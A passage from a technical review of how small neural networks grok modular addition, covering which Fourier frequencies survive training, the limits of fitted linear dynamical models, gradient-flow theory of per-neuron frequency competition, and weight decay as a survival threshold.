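Ding and colleagues trained the same starting embedding 50 times, each time with new random weights in the later layers and a new training set. A frequency's survival rate is the share of these runs in which it ended as a circle. Across ten starting embeddings, the correlation between survival rate and starting signal was 0.85, so in a linear fit the starting signal would account for about 72 percent of the variation in survival rates. The outcome of a single run is harder to predict than a rate averaged over 50 runs.

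A correlation does not show that the signal itself matters, so they also changed the signal directly. They took a starting embedding, enlarged or shrank the Fourier coefficient of one arbitrary frequency, transformed it back and trained the network. The frequency survived in nearly every run when its signal was far above the average of the others, and rarely when it was far below. This is their best evidence that the starting signal affects which circles form.

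Weight decay made every signal shrink over the first four steps, but frequencies whose signals shrank less were also more likely to survive. A linear classifier that used both the starting signal and its early change separated survivors from dead frequencies with 83.8 percent accuracy. However, if four of the 29 frequencies survive, labeling every frequency dead is right 86.2 percent of the time. The classifier's accuracy is informative only if the data contained a more even mix of survivors and dead frequencies, and the paper does not report the mix.

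A third measure, how closely the numbers already resemble a circle at the start, gave inconclusive results.

Starting signals cannot fully determine which frequencies survive, because runs with the same embedding ended with different circles. In 575-lab's *Grokking on modular addition*, two transformer runs with p = 113 matched even more closely, with identical settings, random seeds and training pairs. One ended with frequencies 21, 26, 34 and 44, while the other also kept frequency 6. The lab attributes the difference to rounding errors that varied between sessions on the graphics processor.

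An early lead does not determine a survivor's final size either. In the run with four frequencies, frequency 34 held 4.7 percent of the embedding's variance at epoch 1,000, and the other three eventual survivors held 2.2 to 2.8 percent each. Frequency 34 formed a clean circle thousands of epochs before the others, but it finished third in size.

### Frequencies that return from zero

Ding and colleagues also constructed embeddings in which only two frequencies had an appreciable signal. They set the smaller to a chosen fraction of the larger and all the others to 0.000001. The largest frequency always survived, and the second survived more often when its initial signal was larger. Yet some networks revived frequencies that had started near zero instead of keeping the two largest.

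In another set of experiments, they removed frequencies from the starting embedding completely. They first trained a network normally and noted its two strongest final frequencies. Then they went back to the same starting embedding, kept only one or two frequencies, and trained again.

| Frequencies kept at the start | Result |
|---|---|
| The strongest final frequency | Others revived, and four circles remained |
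| The two strongest final frequencies | The two were enough, with test loss as low as 10⁻⁷ |
| One random frequency | At least three circles remained |
| Two random frequencies | At least three circles remained |

The second row complicates another of their results, in which a fully trained network needed three circles to bring the loss near zero when they deleted the others. The rest of that network had learned to work with all of its circles, whereas a network that trains with two suitable circles from the start can do without a third.

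None of their experiments produced a network that settled on a single circle. One circle is enough to solve the task in principle, but for p = 59 its score for the right answer exceeds the highest score for a wrong answer by only 0.0057. McCracken and colleagues did find single-frequency solutions, but only rarely and at the edge of the range of training settings they searched, which they attribute to the small margin.

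The revivals conflict with the ecological model that inspired the work. In the Lotka-Volterra equations, a population's growth is proportional to its size, so a species at zero stays at zero. The deep linear equations suggest how a network can differ. There, a feature's strength is a product ab, and the simple growth law assumes that a and b are equal. Deleting a frequency from the embeddings sets a to zero but leaves b in place, so the later layers still respond to that frequency. The equation for a then becomes da/dt = cbE, which is not zero while any error remains, so the frequency can return.

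### From a quadratic fit to a linear one

Ding and colleagues first fitted an equation with linear and quadratic terms. If x_i is the signal of frequency i, it has the form

$$\frac{dx_i}{dt}=\sum_j \alpha_{ij}x_j+\sum_{j\le k}\beta_{ijk}x_jx_k.$$

This is more general than the Lotka-Volterra equations because a signal's growth can depend on terms that do not contain that signal. A frequency can therefore grow again after falling to zero.

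The fit had an R² close to 1, meaning it accounted for almost all the variation in the data. But when Ding and colleagues used the equations to compute a whole trajectory, errors accumulated and the calculation quickly became unstable, which they attribute to overfitting. Each of the 29 equations has 29 linear and 435 quadratic coefficients, for a total of 13,456. Regression adjusts these to match the rates of change along the observed curve, but does not constrain the equations away from it. A computed trajectory soon strays from the curve, where the quadratic terms can magnify small errors.

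They then dropped the quadratic terms and added a constant for each frequency:

$$\frac{dx}{dt}=Ax+b.$$

Here x is the list of 29 signals, A a 29 × 29 matrix and b a list of 29 constants. A positive entry A_ij means that a larger signal at frequency j raises the growth rate of frequency i, which they interpret as collaboration. They interpret a negative entry as competition. From a starting point x(0), the solution is

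$$x(t)=e^{At}x(0)+\left(e^{At}-I\right)A^{-1}b,$$

where I is the identity matrix and e^{At} is the matrix version of the exponential function. Along each eigenvector of A, the solution grows or decays at a rate set by the eigenvalue, with oscillations if the eigenvalue is complex.

Fitted by ordinary linear regression, this system followed the observed curves almost perfectly. Lasso regression, which sets many coefficients to zero by penalizing the sum of their absolute values, gave an extremely sparse matrix whose trajectories were still close to the data. This matrix had no inverse, so 10⁻⁸ was added to its diagonal before the solution formula was applied.

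They fitted the linear system only to the first 1,000 steps. The loss gradient on the embeddings peaked around step 100 and was close to zero after step 1,000. They argue that if later data were included, the regression would mainly fit the effects of weight decay rather than the interactions between frequencies.

That argument is doubtful for the surviving circles. Each step of weight decay multiplies a weight by 1 − 0.01 × 0.5 = 0.995, which alone would halve a signal every 69 steps. The surviving circles stay large until step 30,000, so updates from the loss must still be offsetting the decay. AdamW can produce such updates from tiny gradients because it divides each gradient by its recent typical size. The cut at 1,000 steps therefore leaves out the long period in which growth and decay balance, and the fit does not ensure that the equations settle at the right final signals.

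### How much the fit shows

The linear system has 29² + 29 = 870 coefficients, or 30 for each signal, and Ding and colleagues fitted a new set for every run. A run provides up to 1,000 measurements of each signal, but these are neighboring points on a smooth curve, so they carry far less information than 1,000 independent measurements would.

Many of the curves are also easy to fit. If only weight decay affected a dead frequency, its signal would follow dx/dt ≈ −0.01x, with time in steps, falling from 7,552 to about 50 after 500 steps and to 0.3 after 1,000. This equation is linear and has no interaction terms, so a good fit to some 25 dying frequencies is weak evidence that the frequencies influence one another.

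The individual interactions are even less certain. Suppose two dying signals keep the same proportions throughout a run, with x₂ = 2x₃. A regression cannot then distinguish an effect of x₂ from an effect of 2x₃ or of 3x₂ − 4x₃, because all three have the same value at every step. The last expression makes frequency 2 seem to help and frequency 3 seem to harm. Lasso chooses among such options by the size of the coefficients, so its choice is not evidence about the mechanism.

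Ecologists face the same difficulty. According to *Identification of dynamic models of microbial communities*, countless different parameter sets can produce the same output when the measurements are too limited. *Deciphering microbial interactions in synthetic human gut microbiome communities* describes a Lotka-Volterra fit with 156 coefficients for 12 species. The data included species grown alone as well as in communities, which helps separate a species' own growth from the effects of its neighbors. A single training run doesn't show how each frequency would grow alone, and networks that started with one frequency soon revived others.

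Ding and colleagues report no predictions for data outside the fit. They computed each trajectory from its starting point alone, which is a stricter check than R², but they compared it with the same run they had used to fit the coefficients. Testing the equations' predictions would require fitting the first 500 steps and predicting the next 500, or using the coefficients from one run to predict another.

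They suggest that a linear equation is not too surprising, because the tangent kernel gives linear equations for sufficiently wide networks. But that result applies in the kernel regime, and most of the features disappear in these runs, so it does not explain the fit.

### Why one linear law cannot describe every run

Suppose the same A and b applied to all runs. At any chosen time T, the signals would then be

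$$x(T)=Mx(0)+c,$$

where the matrix M and the list c are the same for every run. Take two starting points and imagine moving along the straight line between them. Under this formula, every final signal changes at a constant rate along the line.

Now suppose that every start on the line leads to at most five survivors. The line contains infinitely many starts but there are finitely many possible sets of survivors, so two starts must have the same set. At both starts, the signals of the other frequencies, of which there are at least 24, are zero. A quantity that changes at a constant rate along the line and is zero at two points is zero everywhere on it, so these frequencies die for every start on the line. The survivors of every run therefore come from the same set of at most five frequencies. The argument extends from a line to any convex region of starting points.

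Real networks don't behave this way. McCracken and colleagues trained 100,000 networks for each of the moduli 89 and 91, changing only the random seed, and every frequency appeared about equally often.

In practice, dead signals are very small instead of exactly zero, but a linear law still fails. Consider an invented example with two frequencies, in which the starting signals (1.1, 0.9) lead to (1, 0) and (0.9, 1.1) lead to (0, 1). These two results fix what a linear law predicts for every other start on the same line:

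| Starting signals | Linear law | Only the larger survives |
|---|---|---|
| (1.02, 0.98) | (0.6, 0.4) | (1, 0) |
| (1.1, 0.9) | (1, 0) | (1, 0) |
| (1.2, 0.8) | (1.5, −0.5) | (1, 0) |

With a small lead, both frequencies survive, but with a large one the equations give a negative signal, which is impossible because the signal is a squared length. For any lead to produce a clear winner, growth in the equations must depend nonlinearly on size.

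A stable linear system also contradicts the survival experiments, in which changing one starting signal changed the outcome. Setting dx/dt to zero gives the resting point −A⁻¹b, which does not depend on the starting signals, and a stable system ends there from every start.

According to *Modern Koopman Theory for Dynamical Systems* (2021), a linear system has either one resting point or infinitely many that fill a subspace, so it cannot have several isolated ones. Three to five survivors out of 29 can form 146,160 combinations, and each combination at which a network stops changing is a separate resting point. Adding more variables to the linear system would not remove this limit. *Koopman invariant subspaces and finite linear representations of nonlinear dynamical systems* (2015) states that an exact linear model of finite size that includes the original variables exists only when the system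 being modeled has a single isolated resting point.

The coefficients fitted to each run must therefore encode which frequencies won that run. There could be legitimate differences in the coefficients between runs, because the later layers and the training set differ. To turn the fit into a predictive theory, someone would have to calculate A and b from the starting weights and training pairs before training begins.

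The fitted equations could also be tested against the task's symmetry. Multiplying every number by the same nonzero constant modulo 59 rearranges the frequencies but leaves the task unchanged. In a law that held for all runs, A_ij could therefore depend only on the ratio of i to j modulo 59, ignoring sign. A would then have 29 free numbers and b would have one, instead of 870 in total. Ding and colleagues plot several sparse matrices but do not check them for this pattern.

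The survivor statistics of McCracken and colleagues do suggest such an interaction. With modulus 91, networks that learned frequency 2 were less likely to learn frequencies 1 and 4. A frequency and its double give high scores to some of the same wrong answers. For p = 59, a wrong answer that scores 0.994 at frequency k can score 0.977 at frequency 2k, so adding frequency 2k does little to rule it out. Because this interaction appears across many independent runs, it is better evidence of competition between particular frequencies than the coefficients fitted to a single run.

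### Whether the counts are final

Some properties of a network keep changing long after it generalizes. Truong (2026), in *At-Grok Is Not Converged*, examined this problem in networks that also had p = 59 and d = 128. The audit measures the effective rank of the embeddings, which is roughly the number of directions they use. If q_i is the share of the total squared size in direction i, the effective rank is

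$$\exp\left(-\sum_i q_i\ln q_i\right).$$

Each circle lies in a plane, so three to five clean circles of equal size have an effective rank of 6 to 10.

When Truong held a network's total weight norm fixed, its effective rank at generalization was typically three to five times its final value. In the networks that generalized fastest, it fell from about 50 to about 7. On modular addition, this compression ended a median of 18,000 steps after generalization. Ding and colleagues counted circles at the end of training, so the main warning does not apply to their counts. The final effective rank of about 7 also matches the number of circles they found.

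Truong also found that in some networks with weight decay of 0.5 and no fixed norm, the effective rank stayed near 22 after generalization, then fell to about 4 in a late second collapse. A count taken before such a collapse could be too high. But those networks trained on 30 percent of the pairs instead of 80 percent and had a different architecture. The same weight decay setting can also shrink weights by different amounts per step, because the shrinkage depends on the learning rate as well. Weights in Ding and colleagues' setup had a decay time of 1/(ηλ) = 200 steps, so their runs lasted about 150 decay times.

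Effective rank can also change while the number of circles stays the same. Suppose four equal circles hold 80 percent of the total squared size and random remnants in 50 other directions hold the rest. The effective rank is then 19. As weight decay removes the remnants, the effective rank falls to 8, the value for four equal circles alone.

Runs that tracked the frequencies themselves suggest a smaller error. In the four-frequency run from 575-lab, test accuracy passed 90 percent at about epoch 10,000. A fifth frequency still accounted for 7 percent of the variance at epoch 12,000 but then disappeared, so a count taken soon after generalization could have been one too high. From epoch 15,000 to 40,000, the frequencies and their shares barely changed.

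Other measures settle earlier. Sager, Vilimelis Aceituno and colleagues (2026), in *Grokking Can Be Steered*, measured how evenly the outgoing weights of a hidden layer are spread across its neurons, on a scale where 1 means perfectly even. In networks with p = 31, the value was 0.997 when the networks first fitted their training pairs and between 0.59 and 0.67 when test accuracy reached 95 percent, and it changed by at most 0.05 after that.

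None of these results gives a specific reason to reject the count of three to five circles. A late collapse might still reduce the count further, and longer runs of the same network could test this directly.

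## Why each neuron ends with a single frequency

Ding and colleagues fitted a new set of coefficients to each finished run, whereas He and colleagues derived equations from gradient flow, for a network simple enough to predict from its starting weights. Their equations track every frequency in every neuron. Each neuron starts with a little of all the frequencies, and the equations explain why one outgrows the rest. They don't explain why some networks keep only three to five circles overall, because the networks in this theory keep every frequency, each in a different group of neurons.

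### Gradient flow with small weights

The network has one hidden layer and receives one-hot inputs. Each neuron has a list of input weights θ, which it applies to both input numbers, a and b, and a list of output weights ξ, with one entry for each candidate answer c. The activation is quadratic, so a neuron adds ξ[c](θ[a] + θ[b])² to the score of c. Training minimizes the cross-entropy summed over all p² pairs, with no weight decay and no test set.

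For each pair, gradient flow pushes the score of an answer by the difference between its target (1 if correct, 0 if wrong) and the probability the network gives it. When all weights are tiny, all scores are close to zero and every answer has a probability close to 1/p. The push on each score is then practically constant, whatever the weights are. The output weights follow

$$\frac{d\xi[c]}{dt} = \sum_{a+b=c}\big(\theta[a]+\theta[b]\big)^2 - \text{(the average of this sum over all } c),$$

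where the sum covers the p pairs whose answer is c, with addition modulo p.

Expanding the square gives θ[a]², θ[b]² and the product 2θ[a]θ[b]. The two squares add up to the same total for every c, so subtracting the average removes them. Only the product remains. Now write θ as a sum of waves with magnitudes α_k and phases φ_k, and let w_k = 2πk/p. Over the p pairs, a wave of frequency k multiplied by a wave of a different frequency adds up to exactly zero. A wave multiplied by itself adds up to (p/2)cos(w_k c + 2φ_k). With β_k and ψ_k for the magnitudes and phases of the output weights, the result is

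$$\frac{d\xi[c]}{dt} = p\sum_k \alpha_k^2\cos(w_k c+2\varphi_k), \qquad \frac{d\theta[a]}{dt} = 2p\sum_k \alpha_k\beta_k\cos(w_k a+\psi_k-\varphi_k).$$

The equation for θ comes from the same cancellation. In both equations, the push at frequency k depends only on the neuron's existing component at frequency k. Neurons don't affect one another either, because they interact only through the network's probabilities, and these stay near 1/p.

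### The equations for magnitude and phase

For one frequency in one neuron, we can drop the index k. The push on the output wave has phase 2φ, and the wave has phase ψ. The angle between them is the phase misalignment, D = 2φ − ψ. The part of the push that lines up with the wave makes the wave larger, at rate pα² cos D. The part at right angles turns ψ toward 2φ, at rate (pα²/β) sin D.

The input wave behaves in a similar way. It grows at rate 2pαβ cos D, and its phase φ turns at rate −2pβ sin D, which changes 2φ twice as fast. The two phases turn toward each other, so both rotations reduce D and their rates add:

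$$\frac{d\alpha}{dt}=2p\,\alpha\beta\cos D,\qquad \frac{d\beta}{dt}=p\,\alpha^2\cos D,\qquad \frac{dD}{dt}=-p\left(4\beta+\frac{\alpha^2}{\beta}\right)\sin D.$$

The main text of the paper prints a minus sign inside the last bracket, while its appendix derives the plus. The online explainer by He and colleagues also has the minus sign, and squares the β in the first term. Two conserved quantities settle the matter. The first two equations alone keep α² − 2β² constant:

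$$\frac{d}{dt}(\alpha^2-2\beta^2)=4p\,\alpha^2\beta\cos D-4p\,\alpha^2\beta\cos D=0.$$

He and colleagues also prove that α²β sin D stays constant. Its rate of change is

$$p\,\alpha^2(4\beta^2+\alpha^2)\sin D\cos D-p\,\alpha^2(4\beta^2+\alpha^2)\sin D\cos D=0.$$

The first term comes from the growth of α and β, and the second from the rotation of D. With the minus sign, the second term would contain 4β² − α², and 2pα⁴ sin D cos D would be left over. The minus sign would also make D move away from zero whenever α is more than twice β.

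The equations describe gradient ascent on the sum of pα_k²β_k cos D_k over all frequencies. Each frequency has its own term in this sum, and the error has not yet changed noticeably. The frequencies are therefore in a race where even a losing frequency grows exactly as it would alone, unlike in the two-feature model, where one feature can slow another.

### A small lead in an aligned neuron

When D is zero, the phases stay aligned. As both magnitudes grow, the constant α² − 2β² becomes negligible beside them, so α approaches √2 β. If α equals √2 β from the start, the growth equations reduce to

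$$\frac{d\beta}{dt}=2p\beta^2, \qquad \beta(t)=\frac{\beta_0}{1-2p\beta_0 t}.$$

The relative growth rate is 2pβ, so a frequency with a 10 percent larger β has a 10 percent higher relative growth rate. A third layer produced the same size-dependent growth in the linear model. A quadratic neuron has this growth with two layers because its output contains the input weights twice and the output weights once.

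With p = 23, two frequencies that start at β = 0.011 and β = 0.010 develop as follows. The time unit assumes a loss summed over all pairs, so these times are not training steps.

| Time | β, starting at 0.011 | β, starting at 0.010 | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.011 | 0.010 | 1.10 |
| 1.00 | 0.022 | 0.019 | 1.20 |
| 1.54 | 0.050 | 0.034 | 1.45 |
| 1.90 | 0.285 | 0.079 | 3.6 |
| 1.95 | 0.827 | 0.097 | 8.5 |

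The leading frequency would become infinite at time 1.98, and the other at time 2.17. Real weights don't become infinite, because their growth slows once the network starts to get answers right.

The small-weight approximation has already failed by time 1.95. By then, the leading frequency in this one neuron can raise a score by up to 8β³, or about 4.5, which multiplies an answer's odds by about 90, so the probabilities are nowhere near 1/23. The approximation may fail much earlier in a network with many neurons. To control the error, He and colleagues require the product of 8M, the largest output weight and the square of the largest input weight to stay below 1, where M is the number of neurons. If the weights in all 512 neurons grew like those of the leading frequency here, this condition would fail at β = 0.05, near time 1.54, when the ratio is only 1.45. This is a worst-case condition,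 since the scores of neurons with different phases partly cancel.

### What the alignment theorem covers

He and colleagues prove three results about these dynamics, under different assumptions. All three assume a quadratic activation and training on the full table.

If a neuron starts with a single frequency, with α and β both equal to a small number κ, its other frequencies remain negligible compared with κ while the weights stay within a constant factor of their starting size. The proof bounds the error of the small-weight approximation and requires κ to be small compared with M^(−1/3), where M is the number of neurons. For 512 neurons, M^(−1/3) is 1/8.

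The alignment theorem uses the same starting weights but drops the approximation error. It states that D tends to zero from any starting value except exactly 180 degrees, and that alignment takes a time of order 1/(pκ). The conserved quantities give the accompanying growth exactly. If R is β divided by its starting value κ, then

$$\sin D(t)=\frac{\sin D(0)}{R\,(2R^2-1)}.$$

A frequency that starts with a misalignment of 90 degrees is aligned to within about 0.6 degrees (0.01 radians) by the time β has grown 3.7-fold. The phases can therefore align while the weights are still small, so the approximation is reasonable for this part of training.

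If D starts above 90 degrees, its cosine is negative and both magnitudes shrink at first. D keeps decreasing, and once it falls below 90 degrees, the magnitudes grow back through the same values. A frequency that starts at 135 degrees returns to its starting size when D reaches 45 degrees, so its growth is delayed but still possible.

The theorem also explains why neurons end with a range of phases. If the starting phases are spread uniformly around the circle, the input phases stay uniform while each output phase moves to twice its input phase, so alignment doesn't favor any particular phase.

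### Which frequency wins

He and colleagues' third result is a corollary about neurons that start with all frequencies at once. It assumes that every frequency starts with the same magnitude κ in both layers and that the phases are independent and uniformly random, and it again leaves out the approximation error. The frequency with the smallest initial misalignment, measured the shorter way around the circle, then becomes the largest. The order of the frequencies by size never changes during the competition. With a probability that approaches 1 as p grows, the largest frequency exceeds all others by any chosen factor within a time of order (log p)/(pκ).

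He and colleagues call this a lottery ticket mechanism, because each frequency in a neuron draws its chances at random before training begins.

The assumption of equal magnitudes has a large effect on the conclusion. Integrating the equations numerically for different starting angles gives the time at which a frequency would become infinite, relative to a perfectly aligned one:

| Starting misalignment | Relative time |
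|---|---|
| 0° | 1.00 |
| 30° | 1.02 |
| 90° | 1.21 |
| 135° | 1.65 |
| 180° | never |

These times are inversely proportional to κ. A frequency that starts at 90 degrees therefore ties with a perfectly aligned one if its magnitudes start 21 percent larger. In ordinary random weights, magnitudes vary far more than that between frequencies, with a standard deviation of about half the mean, so magnitude should often matter more than phase. In their explainer, He and colleagues say that phase alignment rather than magnitude determines the winning feature, but that holds only when the magnitudes start equal. Both mattered in their simulations of varied starting points, where the largest magnitudes after 10,000 steps belonged to frequencies that had started both large and well aligned.

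The lead from phase alone also develops late. With p = 23, a neuron has 11 frequencies, and the two smallest misalignments average 15 and 30 degrees. In the equations, the magnitude of the frequency at 30 degrees becomes infinite only about 1.5 percent later than that of the one at 15 degrees. The winner has to grow to about 490 times its starting size before it is ten times as large as this competitor. The quadratic experiments by He and colleagues used κ = 0.02, so β would have to reach almost 10, and the small-weight equations would fail long before that. For a tenfold lead while β is still below 0.05, κ would have to be about 0.0001.

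The corollary therefore identifies which frequency leads, but at ordinary starting scales it doesn't show that this frequency eliminates the others. Showing that also requires analyzing what happens after the scores have grown.

### Why one frequency per neuron is the best arrangement

A result about the end of training fills part of this gap. In *Feature emergence via margin maximization*, Morwani, Edelman and colleagues (2023) asked which network has the largest margin for a given weight norm. The margin is the smallest amount, across all pairs, by which the correct answer's score exceeds the highest wrong score.

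They studied quadratic networks with separate input weights u and v for the two numbers and output weights w. They proved that if the network has at least 4(p − 1) neurons, every maximum-margin solution on the full table has one frequency per neuron. Each neuron's three lists of weights have equal magnitudes, and its output phase is the sum of its two input phases. If both inputs share weights, the output phase is twice the input phase, as in the work of He and colleagues. The proof also shows that every frequency appears in at least one neuron.

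The reason for a single frequency is a short calculation. Averaged over all pairs and wrong answers, a neuron's contribution to the margin is proportional to

$$\sum_{k\neq 0}\hat u(k)\,\hat v(k)\,\hat w(-k),$$

where the hats denote Fourier coefficients. Each term is a product of three coefficients, while the norm limits the sum of their squares. Suppose a neuron divides its squared norm equally between two frequencies. Each coefficient shrinks by a factor of √2, so each product shrinks by a factor of 2√2. Two such products add up to 71 percent of what one frequency could produce alone. Mixing frequencies inside a neuron wastes norm.

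He and colleagues show that when the weights are small, as they are at the start of training, minimizing the cross-entropy is approximately the same as maximizing the average margin. The race therefore begins with the same cubic objective that makes mixed neurons inefficient.

But the theorem describes the best solution, not how training reaches it. It applies only when the penalty on the weights is vanishingly small and training finds the lowest possible loss. It also cannot predict which frequency a neuron will end with, since all frequencies give the same margin.

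The result that every frequency appears depends on the norm. Morwani and colleagues use one that adds up the cubes of the neurons' weight norms. A quadratic neuron's output also grows with the cube of its weight norm, so dividing the same output among many neurons doesn't increase the total. Ordinary weight decay adds up squares instead, so its penalty is smaller when fewer neurons produce a quadratic network's output.

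In their experiments with p = 71, quadratic networks trained with the cubic norm ended with almost exactly one frequency per neuron. In ReLU networks with ordinary weight decay, the strongest frequency typically accounted for about 90 percent of a neuron's input power. *Fourier Circuits in Neural Networks and Transformers* (2024) extends the theorem to sums of more than two numbers, where each neuron again has one frequency and the network uses every frequency.

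Mean-field analyses treat the neurons as a continuous distribution in the limit of infinite width. He and colleagues compare their work with two of these, by Tian in 2024 and by Wang and Wang in 2025, which use a modified squared loss. Both analyses track sums, over all neurons, of products of two input coefficients and one output coefficient. Each sum tends to 1 if all three coefficients have the same frequency and to 0 otherwise. A sum of 0 is expected if every neuron has a single frequency, but it could also occur if contributions from neurons with mixed frequencies cancel. The equations of He and colleagues describe each neuron in more detail but apply to a shorter part of training.

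The frequencies are symmetric because the inputs are one-hot. *Alternating Gradient Flows* (2025) analyses a quadratic network whose input encoding contains some frequencies more strongly than others, and this network learns the strongest frequencies first.

### Experiments on the full table

He and colleagues trained a network of 512 neurons with p = 23, using a learning rate of 0.0001 and no weight decay. The single frequencies and doubled phases they found match the theory, even though the network used ReLU neurons and the AdamW optimizer.

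With this many neurons, it is not surprising that all 11 frequencies appear. If each neuron's winning frequency were independent of the others and all frequencies were equally likely to win, each frequency would win in about 47 neurons. Under these assumptions, the chance that at least one frequency would be missing is less than 1 in 10²⁰.

Within each frequency, the phases were spread almost evenly around the circle, and the magnitudes were similar across neurons. This variety is useful because a single neuron's output contains unwanted waves that depend on its phase. When He and colleagues add up neurons with evenly spread phases, those waves cancel. For a quadratic network with all frequencies equally represented, the remaining score of answer c is proportional to

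$$-1+\frac p2\,[c=a+b]+\frac p4\,[c=2a]+\frac p4\,[c=2b],$$

where each bracket is 1 if the equation holds modulo p and 0 otherwise. For 3 + 7 with p = 23, the correct answer 10 scores 10.5, the answers 6 and 14 score 4.75, and all others score −1. Twice each input remains as a false candidate, but its score is always well below the correct one.

He and colleagues also found that a wide network has a much lower loss when its neurons have different winning frequencies. They built networks of 128 neurons with fixed magnitudes and evenly spread phases, and varied the number of frequencies. The average loss was 1.64 with one frequency, 0.60 with two, 0.029 with four and about 7 × 10⁻¹⁵ with all 11. With all 11 frequencies but phases limited to a fifth of the circle, the loss was 4.82.

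They tracked one neuron that started with small random weights at all 11 frequencies. The frequency with the smallest initial misalignment aligned first, and after about step 1,000 its magnitude grew much faster than the others, which kept growing slowly. The equations predict this pattern, but the result from one neuron isn't enough to separate the effect of phase from that of magnitude.

The quadratic activation makes the theory tractable but works poorly in practice. Neurons also compete with one another, because each grows faster as it gets larger, so a few with well-aligned phases dominate the output before the others have developed. He et al. report that this often makes training unstable, and suggest normalizing the gradient as a remedy.

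ReLU networks avoid this imbalance, but the proofs about the race don't cover them. He et al. show that a ReLU neuron with one frequency mostly keeps it. The gradient also adds some weight at multiples of that frequency, falling roughly as 1/r² for the r-th multiple. At the main frequency, an aligned neuron's weights keep growing without changing phase. In their runs, alignment took about 8,000 steps with ReLU and 5,000 with the quadratic activation.

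These results don't establish how one frequency comes to dominate a ReLU neuron that starts with all of them. A ReLU neuron's output is proportional to its input weights, not their square, so while the weights are small, a lone aligned frequency grows exponentially, at a relative rate that doesn't depend on its size. The accelerating growth in the table for p = 23 would therefore not occur. However, frequencies in a ReLU neuron interact from the start, because together they determine which pairs activate it. A larger frequency could gain its advantage by controlling when the neuron is active, but the equations for independent frequencies don't describe this.

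Swapping the activation after training gives some support for applying the quadratic theory to ReLU networks. When He and colleagues replaced ReLU in a trained network with the absolute value or the square, accuracy stayed at 100 percent. With x or x³, it fell to about 4 percent, roughly chance level. ReLU is half the sum of x and its absolute value, and the x part cancels when the phases are evenly spread. The trained network therefore relies on the absolute value, which treats positive and negative inputs alike, as the square does. This result is stronger evidence about what the trained network computes than about how training produced it.

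### Three stages when some pairs are missing

To produce grokking, He and colleagues trained the same kind of network on a random 75 percent of the pairs, with a weight decay of 2.0. The proofs no longer apply here. The products of two different waves sum to zero only when the sum includes every pair with a given answer. For p = 23, removing a random quarter of the pairs typically leaves a remainder about 12 percent as large as the sum for a wave multiplied by itself. The frequencies in a neuron can then affect one another even while the weights are small.

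He and colleagues tracked four kinds of progress measure. They recorded loss and accuracy on both sets of pairs, and the average size of the weights. The average of |sin D| for each neuron's dominant frequency measured misalignment. The last measure was the inverse participation ratio, which shows how concentrated a neuron's Fourier coefficients are. For a list of coefficients ν it is

$$\frac{\sum_i \nu_i^4}{\left(\sum_i \nu_i^2\right)^2},$$

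which is 1 if a single coefficient is nonzero and 1/n if n coefficients are equal. Sine and cosine parts count separately, so neurons with one frequency each and random phases would average 0.75.

They divide the run into three stages:

| Stage | Steps | Test accuracy at the end | Size of the weights |
|---|---|---|---|
| Memorization | 0 to about 2,200 | about 70% | grows quickly |
| Fast generalization | about 2,200 to 10,000 | about 95% | still grows |
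| Slow cleanup | after about 10,000 | approaches 100% | shrinks |

As in the transformer of Merrill and colleagues, the early test accuracy comes from test pairs whose swapped version is in the training set. This network always gives the same output for (a, b) and (b, a), because it adds the input weights of a and b. About 72 percent of the test pairs should have their swapped version in the training set, and the network failed on all the others.

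Memorization happened in two stages. By step 1,000, the network had learned the training pairs that appeared in both orders, but its accuracy on those that appeared in only one order had dropped to zero. Test accuracy fell from 5 percent to zero over the same period. By step 2,200, the network had fitted the remaining training pairs, which also gave it the right answers on their swapped versions in the test set.

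Even at that point, many neurons already had a dominant frequency and smaller amounts of others. He and colleagues interpret this as the same race, disturbed by the missing pairs. During fast generalization, the dominant frequencies kept growing while the rest faded, and the concentration measure rose. They attribute the growth to the loss and the fading to weight decay. In the last stage, the loss gradient was so small that weight decay dominated and slowly shrank the weights.

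This account differs from the one in which a lookup table competes with a set of circles. Here the memorized solution was an imperfect version of the final one, in the same neurons, rather than a separate circuit that the network later discarded. The weights also grew during most of the improvement on test pairs, whereas in Nanda and colleagues' transformer the total squared size of the weights fell while the circles formed. Both accounts could be right for their own networks, because the experiments used different architectures and trained on different shares of the pairs (75 percent here, 30 percent for the transformer).

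The evidence for the three stages is a set of curves that change together, which shows when the extra frequencies disappeared but doesn't isolate the cause. Training on the same split without weight decay would show whether the loss alone could remove them. The magnitude and phase equations can't be used to determine this, because they don't include weight decay and stop applying before the network has memorized its training pairs.

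## Weight decay as a survival threshold for neurons

He and colleagues start by splitting each neuron's weights into frequencies. *Probability-Signature Dynamics* (Wang, Yao and colleagues, 2026) instead derives the frequencies from statistics of the training data. It also includes weight decay, which sets the minimum size a frequency needs in order to grow.

### From training statistics to frequencies

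Their network has one hidden layer. Each neuron has input weights u for the first number, input weights v for the second, and output weights w. The neuron adds w[c]σ(u[a] + v[b]) to the score of answer c, where σ is a smooth activation function. While the weights are small, σ is approximately the sum of a linear and a quadratic term, and the network gives every answer a probability near 1/p. The gradient then depends on the training data only through a few conditional probabilities. *Probability Signature* (Yao and Xu, 2025) introduced these probabilities to explain how embeddings are arranged in language models.

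The straight-line part of σ brings in the probability of each answer given one of the input numbers. On the full addition table this probability is always 1/p, because for any a, each answer occurs with exactly one b. Its contribution therefore cancels. What remains comes from σ″, the curvature of the activation at zero:

$$\frac{du[a]}{dt}=\frac{\sigma''}{p}\Big(\sum_{b,c}\Pr(b,c\mid a)\,v[b]\,w[c]-\bar v\,\bar w\Big)-\lambda u[a].$$

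Here v̄ and w̄ are averages over the p entries. The equations for v and w have the same form.

For p = 5 and a = 2, the pairs (b, c) that occur are (0, 2), (1, 3), (2, 4), (3, 0) and (4, 1). The matrix of joint probabilities is a cyclic shift by two places, divided by p. Each value of a gives a shift by a different distance. If shifting a vector by one place only multiplies it by a constant ω, then every other shift also multiplies it by a constant. Shifting it by one place p times restores the original vector, so ω^p = 1. The only such vectors are the Fourier waves, which are therefore eigenvectors of every shift.

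Let U, V and W be the complex Fourier coefficients of u, v and w at one nonzero frequency. They obey

$$\frac{dU}{dt}=C\,\overline V\,W-\lambda U,\qquad \frac{dV}{dt}=C\,\overline U\,W-\lambda V,\qquad \frac{dW}{dt}=C\,UV-\lambda W,$$

where C = σ″/p² and the bar reverses a coefficient's phase. No other frequency appears, so each one has its own three-variable system.

The derivation implies that an activation without curvature at zero should fail, and experiments with different activations are consistent with this. Linear networks could hardly fit even the training set, and networks with the S-shaped tanh function, which has no curvature at zero, generalized poorly. Quadratic and ReLU networks generalized well with suitable weight decay, although the expansion doesn't apply to ReLU because it has a kink at zero.

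### The smallest size that can grow

Suppose that U, V and W are equal and real, with common value x. The system reduces to

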